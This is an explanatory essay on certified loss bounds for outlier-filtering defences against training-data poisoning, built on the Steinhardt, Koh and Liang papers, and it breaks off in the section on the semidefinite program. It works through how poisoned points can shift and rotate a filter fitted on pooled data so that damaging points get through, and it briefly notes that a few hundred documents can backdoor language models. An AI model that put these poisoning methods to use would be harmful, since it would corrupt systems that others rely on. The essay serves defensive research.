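# Certified loss bounds for outlier-filtering defences, and what happens when the filter is fitted on poisoned data

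## Poisoned training data, outlier filters and what a filter is fitted on

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. Many systems learn from material supplied by strangers, such as emails, product reviews and images from the web, and some of those strangers can add examples chosen to make the trained model worse. A targeted attack aims to cause errors on particular inputs, such as a spammer's own messages, while an indiscriminate attack raises the model's error on ordinary inputs generally. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies indiscriminate attacks on defenders who delete outliers before training, and computes an approximate upper limit on the damage any such attack could do.

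Poison that looks just like clean data will hardly change the model, so harmful poison ought to look different, and deleting outliers should remove it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives this as the intuition behind a family of defences known as data sanitisation. However, a filter needs some estimate of where normal data lie, and if that estimate comes from a training set that already contains poison, the attacker has influenced it. The strongest limits of 2017 were for a filter that uses the true centre of each class, which no real defender knows.

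### The game between attacker and defender

Steinhardt and colleagues model the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. It starts with n clean training points drawn from a true distribution. Each point is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers describing an email or an image and y is its label, +1 or −1. The attacker studies these points and adds εn of their own, choosing both the numbers and the labels. The defender receives the mixed data, deletes whatever the filter rejects, and trains a model on the rest. The attacker wants the model to have a high average loss on new points from the true distribution, and the defender wants that loss to be low.

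The poison fraction ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. At ε = 30% there are 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean points, so poison makes up 23% of the pool. The filters that matter most here work class by class, so it also helps to define the class poison share w, the fraction of one class's training points that are poisoned after the poison has been added. If the two classes start out equally large and the attacker puts all the poison into one of them, ε = 30% gives that class 30 poisoned points for every 50 clean ones, and w is 37.5%. At ε = 3% the class has 3 poisoned points for every 50 clean ones, and w is under 6%.

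The attacker in this game knows the clean data and the defender's whole procedure. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this with the usual computer security principle that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret, and they add that determined attackers can often reconstruct the details. Koh and colleagues let the attacker see the test set as well. These assumptions make a guarantee stronger, since a limit that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one. A successful attack becomes somewhat weaker evidence, because it shows that the damage is possible but an outsider who knows less might not manage it. The attacker can only add points, not alter or remove clean ones. Systems take in new data all the time, whereas changing old records would require a break-in.

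### The classifier and its loss

The defender trains a linear classifier. It consists of a list of weights θ, one per feature, and it predicts the sign of the weighted sum ⟨θ, x⟩. (Some versions add a constant to the sum.) Multiplying that sum by the true label gives the margin, y⟨θ, x⟩, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the point moves further onto the correct side. Training minimises the hinge loss, the loss of the support vector machine (SVM):

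ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩)

A point with margin 2 has a hinge loss of 0. A point with margin 0.5 has a loss of 0.5 even though the prediction is correct, because it lies too near the boundary, and a point with margin −3 has a loss of 4. Every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss on a set of points is at least the fraction that the model misclassifies. An upper limit of 0.1 on the average loss therefore also limits the error rate to 10%.

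The hinge loss has no upper limit, so a single distant poisoned point can have a loss in the hundreds and pull the weights towards itself. Without a filter, one poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily. Koh and colleagues point out that if the defender could minimise the number of training errors instead, each poisoned point could add at most one error, and the attack could raise the error on the clean training data by at most ε, which is three percentage points for 3% poison. Minimising the number of errors directly is computationally hard, so practitioners minimise a convex substitute such as the hinge loss.

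Regularisation partly limits this by keeping the weights small. The 2017 work uses a hard cap on the length of θ, while the 2018 work adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The 2017 argument also uses regularisation to relate training loss to loss on fresh data. If the weights are small enough and there is enough data, the two losses stay close, so a limit on training loss gives an approximate limit on loss on fresh data.

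### The sphere and the slab

A filter amounts to a rule about which labelled points may enter training. The set of all points that it lets through is its feasible set. Steinhardt and colleagues worked with two such rules, both built from the class centres μ₊ and μ₋, which are the mean positions of the positive and the negative points. For a point x with a positive label the rules are:

Sphere: ‖x − μ₊‖ ≤ r₊

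Slab: |⟨x − μ₊, μ₊ − μ₋⟩| ≤ s₊

For a negative label, the two centres swap and the thresholds are r₋ and s₋. The sphere filter, which the 2018 paper calls the L2 defence, removes points that are too far from their class centre in any direction. The slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two centres.

With two features, the rules can be drawn in the plane. Suppose the positive centre is at (3, 0), the negative centre is at (−3, 0), r₊ = 2 and s₊ = 6. The sphere for the positive class is then a disc of radius 2 around (3, 0), and the slab is a vertical strip. The slab formula multiplies a point's horizontal distance from the positive centre by 6, the distance between the centres. A threshold of 6 therefore allows a horizontal distance of up to 1, so the strip runs from 2 to 4 on the horizontal axis and has no vertical limit. A positive point at (3, 10) passes the slab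 but fails the sphere. One at (1.5, 0) is within the disc, since it is 1.5 from the centre, but it fails the slab. A defender who applies both rules keeps the positive points in the part of the disc that lies inside the strip.

In two dimensions the slab appears to cut only a little off the disc, but it is more useful in high dimensions. If each of 784 features varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean point would lie about 28 from its own class centre. A sphere wide enough to keep that point would also admit a poisoned point displaced by 28 directly towards the other class. The slab limits displacement in that direction, which is the one in which the classes differ. A tight threshold on either filter deletes clean points along with poison. Steinhardt and colleagues mention thresholds that remove 30% of the data, while Koh and colleagues remove 5% of each class.

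### Three sources for the centres

The formulas leave open where μ₊ and μ₋ come from, and there are three possible answers.

The filter's centres can come from the true distribution itself. A filter with these centres is called an oracle filter, and it is limited to theory and experiments because a defender who knew the true distribution would hardly need the training data. Oracle filters are a type of fixed filter, which is a filter whose feasible set the poisoned data cannot change. A fixed filter need not be an oracle. Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of a text filter that admits only documents made up of words from an approved list. Anyone can write such a list before the data arrive, and poisoned data cannot add words to it.

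A defender can also compute the centres from a trusted set, a separate sample believed to be free of poison. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) analyses the sphere and slab in this form, with an initial clean sample that the attacker knows about but cannot alter. As long as the sample is clean, the filter is fixed. Its estimated centres will differ from the true ones because of sampling error, but the attacker does not control that error. The defender does need such a sample, which *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) calls a base set. By that paper's count, published defences assume anything from 100 verified examples to a fifth of the training data.

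The remaining option is to fit the filter on the pooled clean and poisoned data, which is all that most defenders have. Such a filter is called data-dependent. According to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), sanitisation defences need the training data, and only a few also need a clean validation set. Koh and colleagues fit all their filters on the pooled data. The defender computes the centres from the whole pool, sets each threshold so that a chosen share of each class falls outside it, deletes those points and trains on the rest. In the 2017 version of the data-dependent slab, the centres come from the pool but the thresholds do not change.

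The two-dimensional picture shows what this does. Suppose the classes are equal, the poison fraction is 25%, and the attacker puts all the poison at (1.5, 0) with positive labels, so that it makes up one third of the positive class. An oracle slab rejects these points because they are 1.5 from the true centre, and 1.5 × 6 = 9 exceeds the threshold of 6. In the pooled data, the poison moves the positive centre from 3 to 2.5. The points are then 1 from their centre and the centres are 5.5 apart, so the slab accepts them, since 1 × 5.5 = 5.5 is within the threshold. The sphere accepts them too. A single such point added to a large clean sample would still be rejected.

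A data-dependent filter makes it much harder to prove a limit on the damage. When the filter is fixed, the attacker picks from a region that is settled in advance, so for any given model it is enough to find the worst point in that region. With a data-dependent filter, whether one poisoned point gets through depends on where all the others are, so the search has to run over whole poisoned sets. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that an attack that gets past even an oracle filter is reason to worry. But a limit proved for the oracle may not hold for a filter fitted on the pool, because the attacker can use poisoned points to shift the fitted filter. Unlike the oracle, a filter fitted on a trusted set can be built in practice, and the attacker cannot shift it, but any guarantee for it depends on the trusted set being clean and its centres being accurate enough.

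### The four datasets

The 2017 and 2018 papers used the same four two-class datasets, and most of the numbers in this debate come from them. The sizes and clean error rates below come from Koh and colleagues. The clean error rate is the error of an SVM trained without poison.

| Dataset | Task | Clean training points (n) | Features (d) | Clean test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1s against 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% |
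| Dogfish | Photographs of dogs against fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% |
| Enron | Spam against ordinary email | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% |
| IMDB | Positive against negative film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% |

The 2017 paper gives 5,166 features for Enron. At a poison fraction of 3%, the attacker adds about 390 points to MNIST-1-7 and 54 to Dogfish. The features are pixel brightnesses for MNIST-1-7, word counts for the two text sets, and outputs of Inception-v3, a neural network for images, for Dogfish. Valid poison must have pixels between 0 and 1 and whole, non-negative word counts, which narrows the feasible set further. Steinhardt and colleagues ignored the pixel limits in their image experiments for simplicity.

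The datasets differ widely in how much damage an attacker can do. MNIST-1-7 has about seventeen training points per feature and two well-separated classes. IMDB has more than three features per training point, most of them words only weakly related to whether a review is favourable, and its class centres are close together. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the best attacks they knew of against undefended linear SVMs, using 3% poison. Test error rose by less than 4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, by about 9 on Dogfish and by more than 30 on Enron. They attribute much of the variation to how far apart the classes are, how widely each one spreads and how large a region the attacker may use. A filter's good result on MNIST-1-7 may therefore be due in large part to the dataset.

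These results come from small tests of linear models and are of historical interest; they don't measure current systems. Linear classifiers are still used, as Suya and colleagues note, for tabular data and on top of features from pretrained networks, as in Dogfish. For large language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) questions earlier work's assumption that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, because even a small percentage of a very large training set is an unrealistic amount of text to plant. The review *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Planting a backdoor is also a different aim from raising average error. The 2017 limits require a convex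 loss, such as the hinge loss of a linear model, so they don't apply to neural networks, whose training loss is not convex.

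## The 2017 bound for a filter that knows the true class centres

Steinhardt and colleagues wanted an upper bound on the test loss that any set of εn poisoned points could cause. Testing a filter against known attacks doesn't give such a bound, because somebody may later find a better attack. Computing the highest loss directly is intractable in general, because it requires searching over every possible poisoned set and training a model on each. They replaced it with a quantity that is easier to compute and, apart from two approximations, is at least as large.

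### From test loss to the minimax loss

Let C(θ) be the average hinge loss of a model θ on the n clean training points, and let P be the set of poisoned points. The loss on the pooled data is then

pooled loss = C(θ) + (1/n) × (total hinge loss of θ on P)

The pooled loss divides both parts by n, the number of clean points, so it is slightly larger than a true average over the pooled points. The defender trains the model θ̂ with the lowest pooled loss among models whose weight vector has length at most ρ.

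The derivation begins by replacing the test loss of θ̂ with its clean training loss, C(θ̂). This is an approximation, and it relies on the cap ρ to keep the two losses close. In an appendix, Steinhardt and colleagues quote a standard result from learning theory on how far apart the two losses can be. With probability 1 − δ, and for every allowed model at once, the difference is at most

ρR × (√(4/n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n))

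where R is the greatest length that a clean input x can have. At 95% confidence the bracket comes to about 0.028 for MNIST-1-7 and 0.076 for Dogfish. The factor ρR must be at least 1, since otherwise no model could give any clean point a loss of zero. The provable margin of error is therefore not small next to the certified losses reported below, which are under 0.1. The published bounds leave this term out, which is one reason to read them as approximate.

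The pooled loss of θ̂ is at least C(θ̂), because the hinge loss is never negative and so adding the poisoned points to the sum cannot lower it. The difference between the two comes from the loss of θ̂ on the poisoned points. It is zero if θ̂ fits those points perfectly. If θ̂ fits them badly, the bound counts their losses as damage to the clean data and overstates the harm.

Steinhardt and colleagues make another approximation by ignoring the clean points that a real filter deletes along with the poison. A model trained on what remains may do worse on the deleted points. In their analysis, the attacker places all the poison inside the feasible set F, and the defender trains on all the clean points plus all the poison. In effect, they assume that the filter removes no clean point that matters. They report that training with and without the deletions gave similar results, but concede that the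 deletions are harder to analyse and could in theory create a vulnerability. One referee, in a report published by NeurIPS (2017), asked them to say more about this to reassure readers that it was not a real concern.

The result of these steps is the minimax loss:

M = max over P inside F of ( min over θ of the pooled loss )

The attacker first chooses the poisoned points to make the loss as high as possible. The defender then sees the pooled data and fits the model with the lowest loss. M is the loss when both sides play optimally.

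### Letting the attacker move last

M is still hard to compute, because the maximum is over whole poisoned sets and each set requires training a separate model. Steinhardt and colleagues instead swap the order of play, so that the defender commits to a model first and the attacker responds to it. The attacker never does worse by moving last, so the swapped value is at least as large as M.

The swap also makes the attacker's problem much simpler. Once the model is fixed, the poisoned points no longer interact, and each one contributes its own loss and nothing else. The attacker can do no better than find the single feasible point with the highest loss and put all εn copies there. This gives the central formula of the paper:

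U(θ) = C(θ) + ε × (highest hinge loss of θ at any point in F)

For every model θ, M ≤ U(θ) holds without approximation. This can also be proved directly, without game theory. The defender's model θ̂ has the lowest pooled loss of all allowed models, so its pooled loss is no higher than that of any reference model θ. The pooled loss of θ is at most U(θ), because each of the εn poisoned points can add no more than the worst loss in F. The bound holds even if the defender never uses or knows about the reference model.

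Suppose some reference model has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data, and its highest loss anywhere in the feasible set is 0.2. At a poison fraction of 30%,

U = 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08

Assuming the filter removes no important clean points, the trained model's average hinge loss on the clean training data is at most 0.08, whatever points the attacker adds. So at most 8% of the clean training points can be on the wrong side of the boundary.

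A different reference model may give a lower limit. A model with a clean loss of 0.04 and a worst feasible loss of only 0.05 gives 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.055. At a poison fraction of 3%, however, the original model gives the lower limit, 0.026 compared with about 0.042. As the poison fraction grows, reducing the loss at the worst feasible point justifies a larger increase in clean loss.

The formula depends on the attacker only through the poison fraction ε and the feasible set F, and an oracle filter fixes F before the attack. If the attacker could shift the filter until it admitted a point with a loss of 3 under the same reference model, the bound would become 0.02 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.92. The clean data and the model would be unchanged, but the bound would be nearly worthless, since a model with all its weights at zero has a loss of 1 on every point. The guarantee therefore depends on F staying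 fixed. The poison fraction also matters, because the same shift at ε = 3% would raise the bound only to 0.11.

### Computing the bound, and an attack to match it

Since any reference model gives a valid limit, what remains is to find the one with the lowest U. Algorithm 1 in the 2017 paper does this by playing the swapped game over and over. It starts from a model with all weights at zero, for which U is 1 + ε, and repeats the following steps:

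1. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model.
2. Compute U for the current model, and keep the lowest value found so far, U*.
3. Change the weights in the direction that lowers the clean loss plus ε times the loss at the point just found, and shrink them if their length exceeds ρ.

The algorithm runs for εn rounds, which at ε = 30% is about 3,900 rounds for MNIST-1-7 and 540 for Dogfish. It returns U*, the certified upper bound, and the list of worst points, one from each round. These εn points form a complete poisoned set, which Steinhardt and colleagues call the candidate attack.

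Finding the worst point is the only step that takes much computation. For the hinge loss, the point with the highest loss is the one with the lowest margin y⟨θ, x⟩, and for a given label the margin is a linear function of x. Minimising a linear function inside a sphere and between two parallel planes is a convex problem that standard software can solve. The algorithm solves it once for each label and keeps the point with the higher loss.

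The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows how the rounds proceed. The class centres are at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each sphere has a radius of 2, and each slab extends 1 to either side of its centre. If the current weights are (0.5, 0.2), the worst positive point is about (2, −1.73), a corner where the sphere meets the edge of the slab. Its margin is 0.65 and its loss is 0.35. To reduce the loss, the update raises the horizontal weight and lowers the vertical one. If the vertical weight drops below zero, the worst point becomes the opposite corner, (2, 1.73), and the next update raises the weight again. The vertical weight settles near zero. With weights of (0.5, 0), every feasible point has a margin of at least 1, so the worst feasible loss is zero. U therefore equals the clean loss at any poison fraction, and an attacker confined to that feasible set could do essentially no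 damage.

Proposition 1 in the paper relates the two outputs. If the trained model after the candidate attack has pooled loss A, then

A ≤ M ≤ U*, and U* − A ≤ Regret(εn) / (εn)

In online learning, the study of algorithms that make a sequence of decisions and incur a loss after each, regret is the total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single model chosen with hindsight. In this game, the loss in each round is U for that round's model, so the average over the rounds is at least U*. The best single model in hindsight is the one with the lowest loss on the clean data plus all the points on the list, which is the model the defender would train after the candidate attack. Its average loss is A. The gap between the bound and the attack is therefore no larger than the average regret.

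For Algorithm 1, Steinhardt and colleagues show that with a suitable step size the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(εn), up to a constant, and often faster. The guarantee is weaker when there are few poisoned points, as with Dogfish at ε = 3%, which allows only 54 rounds. We can judge a particular result without the regret formula, because A and U* are both computable. If they are close, no attack within the feasible set could achieve a much higher pooled loss, and no better analysis could lower the limit on M by much. A large gap means that either the attack is too weak or the bound is too loose, but we can't tell which from A and U* alone.

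One NeurIPS referee at first doubted that A ≤ M, because the candidate attack collects points from early rounds, before the algorithm has converged, and so need not be the best possible attack. After reading the reply to the reviews, the referee agreed that this does not matter. M is the highest loss that any feasible attack can cause once the defender has responded, so every attack gives a value no higher than M. The referee had also argued that failing to find a damaging attack should not count as proof of robustness. That would be a serious objection to a paper that only reported attacks, but the claim of robustness here depends on U*, which is valid however poor the attack is.

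### Results on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the sphere and slab together, with the true class centres, to both image datasets. At a poison fraction of 30%, U* stayed below 0.1 on each. Since the error rate cannot exceed the average hinge loss, this certifies a test error below 10%. That limit depends on the approximations described above, in particular the use of training loss to approximate test loss.

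They then tested the filter against the candidate attack, gradient descent and label flipping. Gradient descent moves the poisoned points step by step to increase the test loss. Label flipping inserts copies of clean points with the opposite label wherever the flipped points are feasible. The candidate attack was consistently the strongest. Gradient descent seemed to get stuck in poor local solutions, and label flipping was too weak. The highest test error from any attack, at any poison fraction up to 30%, was 4%.

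The 4% error comes from tests of three attacks, so another attack might exceed it, whereas the 10% limit covers every attack that adds up to 30% poison, subject to the approximations. The candidate attack came close to U* when measured by hinge loss, as expected from Proposition 1, so the gap between the two figures does not suggest that a much stronger attack exists. Part of the gap arises because hinge loss also penalises points that the model classifies correctly but with too little margin. An attack designed to maximise the number of errors instead of the loss might push the error somewhat above 4%.

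The experiments also help to show how much slack the derivation introduces. Except at small poison fractions, the trained model fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so the inequality between its loss on the clean data and its pooled loss was nearly tight. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that, on these datasets, any point that passes the filter is easy to fit without harming the rest of the model. Fitting the poisoned points does little to lower the pooled loss until there are enough of them, so at small fractions they keep some loss of their own.

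Most of the poison in the candidate attack on MNIST-1-7 sat tightly around one point on the boundary of the feasible set, and all of it was in the negative class, although the method doesn't force the attacker to concentrate the poison. The boundary location follows from the formula, because a linear function reaches its extreme values on the boundary of a region.

These are good results for the defender, although how good depends on the comparison. A test error of 4% is small next to the share of poison in the pooled data, which is 23% at ε = 30%, but it would be roughly three to six times the clean error rate, which is 1.3% on Dogfish and 0.7% on MNIST-1-7. The certified limit of 10% is about eight times the clean rate on Dogfish and fourteen times the clean rate on MNIST-1-7. Suya and colleagues measure damage by the absolute increase in error, as most of this literature does, but note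 that the ratio to the initial error may matter more in security-critical applications.

### IMDB and Enron

The same filter, again using the true centres, did much worse on text. On IMDB, the candidate attack added 750 fabricated reviews to 25,000 real ones, a poison fraction of 3%, and raised the test error from 12% to 23%. Because the true centres were fixed, the poisoned reviews could not move the feasible set, and they did this damage from inside it.

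Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to IMDB's high dimension and large number of irrelevant features. Both enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes further apart. The sphere must be large enough to admit ordinary reviews, which differ from the average review in many words unrelated to sentiment. The attacker can move a poisoned point that full distance along whichever words the model weights. The slab limits movement only along the line between the two centres, so it doesn't prevent this in other directions.

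A simplified calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose again that the centres are 6 apart, that the slab allows 1 on either side of each centre, and that the features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Let the model have a weight of 0.5 along the line between the centres and weights with a combined length of 0.1 in the other directions. At the inner edge of the slab, the weight along the line contributes a margin of 1. The attacker uses the remaining radius to move the point in the direction where the other weights reduce that margin.

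| | 784 features | 89,527 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approximate radius of the sphere | 28 | 299 |
| Highest loss in the feasible set | 2.8 | 30 |
| Amount added to U at ε = 3% | 0.08 | 0.90 |

Word counts are not independent and do not all vary equally, so these numbers are not estimates for IMDB, but they do show how features that carry no information about the class can make a guarantee useless. A reference model could avoid the problem by putting no weight on the other directions, but it would then have to separate the classes using only the line between their centres. On IMDB the centres are close together, so such a model would probably have a high loss on the clean data, and that loss would make U large.

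Later work by Suya and colleagues supports this account, though they did not test IMDB. They prove a version of the bound for the true distribution rather than a finite sample. The poisoned model's error is at most the clean loss of the clean-data model plus ε times a term that grows with the size of the attacker's region. They measure that size along the direction of the model's weights, the only direction that affects its predictions. Without any filter, the distance between the classes divided by the size of the region is 0.23 for MNIST-1-7, 0.05 for Dogfish and 0.01 for Enron. The distance between the classes divided by their spread is 6.25, 5.14 and 1.18, in the same order. Attacks do more damage on the datasets that score lower on both measures.

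Suya and colleagues' test of the sphere and slab on Enron is useful because it changes only one of these quantities. Adding the filter raised the ratio of class distance to region size from 0.01 to 0.11, which left the attacker far less room, but the ratio of class distance to spread stayed at about 1.18. The best attack still raised test error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without the filter. Shrinking the attacker's region does not separate classes that overlap. The researchers caution that their comparison across datasets shows correlation and does not establish cause.

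For both text datasets, there was a large gap between the upper bound and the candidate attack. Much of it comes from the requirement that a document contain a whole number of each word. Steinhardt and colleagues dropped this requirement when computing the upper bound, U*, because it makes finding the worst feasible point an integer problem, which can be very slow to solve. The bound remains valid because the larger region still includes all real documents, but the region also includes documents with fractional word counts, which no real attacker could create.

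The attack, by contrast, has to consist of valid documents, and the approximations used to find them make it weaker. For Enron, Steinhardt and colleagues used a solver that finds approximately optimal whole-number solutions. IMDB was too large for that solver, so they found the best fractional point and randomly rounded each count up or down. Rounding tends to move a point away from its class centre. If 1,000 words each have a fractional count of 0.01, they contribute 0.1 to the point's squared length. After random rounding, about ten of the words have a count of 1 and the rest have 0, so they contribute about 10. The sphere filter may then reject the rounded document even though it would have accepted the fractional one. According to Koh and colleagues, the 2017 attack allowed for this by aiming for a smaller radius, which generally made it less effective. Their own min-max attack from 2018,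 which handles rounding better, reached 29% on IMDB at the same poison fraction, against filters fitted on the pooled data.

The bound's looseness does not cast doubt on whether an attacker can damage an IMDB classifier behind an oracle filter, because Steinhardt and colleagues built the attack and measured the result. But it leaves open how much worse a perfect attack could be, and what the true worst case is for Enron. One of the NeurIPS referees pointed out that the IMDB figure is also limited to a particular linear model with a particular loss and regularisation. Some other model might hold up better on the same poisoned reviews.

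### Convex losses and clean data

The guarantee depends on the defender finding the model with the lowest pooled loss. The direct proof of M ≤ U(θ) used this when it compared θ̂ with the reference model. For a convex loss, such as the hinge loss on a linear model, training can get arbitrarily close to the minimum. With a non-convex loss, training may stop at a local minimum, and Steinhardt and colleagues warn that an attacker could try to steer it into a bad one. The algorithm might still produce useful attacks in that case, but its upper bounds would no longer be valid.

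The method extends more easily to other filters. It needs a fixed feasible set and an efficient way to find the point in that set with the highest loss. For SVMs and logistic regression, finding that point means maximising a linear function over the set, which is often possible even when the set is discrete. Steinhardt and colleagues mention filters that use the covariance of the clean data, or a language model that screens out unnatural text. They also adapt the method to a sphere and slab with estimated centres, but Proposition 1 does not hold in that case.

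"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" presents the bound, U, as a tool for designing defences, not as a guarantee for a deployed system. Computing U requires C(θ), the loss on the clean training data, and a defender facing possible poison doesn't know which points are clean. For the oracle filter, the calculation also requires the true class centres, which that defender doesn't have. A designer can instead run the calculation on several known clean datasets of the relevant kind, such as labelled images, and gain some confidence in a filter before using it elsewhere.

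## The same filter with centres estimated from poisoned data

Steinhardt and colleagues repeated their analysis for the data-dependent version of the sphere and slab. For a positive point, the slab rule becomes

|⟨x − μ̂₊, μ̂₊ − μ̂₋⟩| ≤ s₊

where μ̂₊ and μ̂₋ are the class centres computed from the pooled data. The sphere rule becomes ‖x − μ̂₊‖ ≤ r₊, and the thresholds r₊ and s₊ keep their values. On MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison, no attack had pushed the test error above 4% when the filter used the true centres. With estimated centres, an attack pushed it to 40%.

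### A filter that the poison helps to set

Every poisoned point contributes to the estimated centres, so an attack is feasible only if all of its points pass the filter fitted on the clean and poisoned data together.

When the centres are estimated from poisoned data, a poisoned point may help the attacker even if the model classifies it with enough margin that its loss is zero. Such a point would be wasted against a fixed filter, but here it can move a centre far enough for the filter to accept a more harmful point. The best attack therefore need not put all its points in one place, and the attacker has to choose them together.

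The bound keeps its earlier form, with one term changed. For any reference model θ,

Ũ(θ) = C(θ) + ε × (highest average hinge loss of θ over any arrangement of poison that passes its own filter)

An arrangement here is a set of locations with weights that add up to 1. Real attacks consist of εn whole points, so their weights are multiples of 1/(εn), but Steinhardt and colleagues allow any weights. Allowing any weights only gives the attacker more options, so it can't make the limit too low.

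Ũ(θ) is at least as large as the minimax loss M, by the same argument as for U(θ), so in principle an upper bound still exists for the estimated filter. However, the last term is difficult to compute, and the bound may be too high to be useful. One referee of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues did not fully understand this maximisation and asked for more detail on how the algorithm extends to it.

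### An example in two dimensions

An example with invented numbers shows how the poison moves the filter. Let the clean centres be (1, 0) for the positive class and (−1, 0) for the negative class, with equally many points in each. The sphere has a radius of 2.5 and the slab threshold is 1. Since the centres are 2 apart, the clean slab allows a positive point to lie up to 0.5 horizontally from its class centre. The attacker puts all the poison at one location and labels it positive.

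Let v be the displacement of the poison from the clean positive centre, and w the class poison share. The poison drags the estimated centre along by w times v. Measured from the estimated centre, the poison is therefore only (1 − w) times as far away as it is from the clean one. The sphere accepts it if

‖v‖ ≤ 2.5 / (1 − w)

At a poison fraction of 30%, w is 0.375 and the poison can be 4 away from the clean centre instead of 2.5.

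For the slab, let a be the distance that the poison has moved towards the negative class. Substituting the estimated centres into the slab rule and rearranging gives

a ≤ 0.5 / (1 − w) + (w/2) × ‖v‖²

The first term is the clean limit of 0.5, stretched a little. The second grows with the square of the poison's total distance from the clean centre, in whatever direction that distance lies. So an attacker can reach further towards the other class by also moving the poison sideways. The furthest reach comes from using the full distance that the sphere allows:

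| Poison fraction (ε) | Class poison share (w) | Greatest distance from clean centre | Furthest reach towards the other class | Rotation of the slab | Distance the slab allows on either side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean filter | 0 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0° | 0.50 |
| 3% | 0.057 | 2.65 | 0.73 | 4° | 0.51 |
| 5% | 0.091 | 2.75 | 0.89 | 7° | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.167 | 3.00 | 1.35 | 14° | 0.55 |
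| 20% | 0.286 | 3.50 | 2.45 | 29° | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.375 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 39° | 1.35 |

The midpoint between the classes is at a reach of 1, and the negative centre is at a reach of 2. At ε = 3%, poison labelled positive must stay on the positive side of the midpoint. At ε = 30%, it can sit at about (−2.8, 1.25), well beyond the negative centre, and still pass the filter as a positive point. The clean filter would reject that point under both rules.

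The slab accepts the poison because the poison has rotated the slab. The poison moves the positive centre from (1, 0) to about (−0.43, 0.47), so the line from the negative centre to the positive one, which was horizontal, now climbs to the right at 39 degrees. The poison lies to the left of the new positive centre and slightly above it. Its leftward displacement contributes −1.37 to the slab product and its upward displacement contributes +0.37, for a total of −1, which is just within the threshold. If the attacker had moved the poison straight to the left, it could have reached only 0.98.

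The slab also widens, because its formula doesn't divide by the distance between the centres. That distance has shrunk from 2 to 0.74, so the same threshold now allows 1.35 on either side of the centre. The widening matters less than the rotation and the shift. If the defender kept the slab at 0.5 on either side, the poison could still reach about 3.4.

No linear model handles poison at that location well. A model with weights (1, 0), which separates the two clean centres, has a loss of 3.8 on every poisoned point, and those points make up 23% of the pool. To give them a margin of 1 while keeping the horizontal weight at 1, the model needs a vertical weight of about 3. A clean positive point at (1, −1) would then have a margin of −2 and be misclassified.

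The effect on the bound is just as large. With a reference model whose weights are (2, 0), no feasible point has any loss under the clean filter, so poison adds nothing to U. With estimated centres, the poison in this example adds about 0.014 at ε = 3% and 1.98 at ε = 30%, and other arrangements might add more. At ε = 30%, a model with all its weights at zero gives a bound of 1.3, so this reference model no longer provides a useful guarantee.

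The table doesn't show that 3% or 5% is always safe, because the second term in the formula for a depends on the square of the sphere's radius. With a radius of 5 instead of 2.5, and everything else the same, the reach at ε = 3% would be about 1.3, which is past the midpoint. The same amount of poison gives the attacker more influence over the slab when the sphere is wide and the centres are close together.

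### Why Proposition 1 no longer applies

In the example at ε = 30%, the locations where a single cluster of poison passes the slab form a ring centred on (−1.67, 0), with an inner radius of 1.69 and an outer radius of 3.37. The points (−2.8, 1.25) and (−2.8, −1.25) are both on the inner edge, but their midpoint is in the hole, so the slab rejects a cluster placed there. At ε = 3% the ring is so large that the part inside the sphere looks like a slightly bent strip.

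A region with a hole is not convex. In a convex set, the average of any two members is also a member, and Proposition 1 depended on this being true of attacks. It fails here even if the attacker splits the poison between two locations that are each acceptable alone. Suppose half of it goes to (−2.8, 1.25) and half to (−2.8, −1.25). The two vertical pulls on the centre cancel, the slab turns back to horizontal, and the slab product for both halves is about −1.37. The filter deletes all the poison. (The sphere rejects it as well, since each half is now 2.68 from the estimated centre.)

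For a fixed filter, Algorithm 1 builds its candidate attack by pooling the worst point from every round, and each point remains feasible whatever else is in the pool. With estimated centres, each round produces a complete arrangement of poison, and the filter can reject all the arrangements when they are combined. The proof that the attack comes close to the bound therefore fails. Any feasible attack still gives a lower limit on M, and Ũ still gives an upper one, but the two may be far apart however long the algorithm runs.

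Steinhardt and colleagues run a modified version of the algorithm anyway. In each round they look for the worst arrangement against the current model, compute Ũ, and update the weights as before. They then generate a separate attack from each arrangement by drawing εn points at random according to its weights, and keep the most damaging attack. They acknowledge that this procedure lacks rigorous guarantees, but report that it often gives good bounds and attacks in practice.

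### The semidefinite program

Each round still requires finding the worst arrangement, which on MNIST-1-7 at ε = 30% could involve about 3,900 separate locations in 784 dimensions. Steinhardt and colleagues reduce this to four locations, two in each class.

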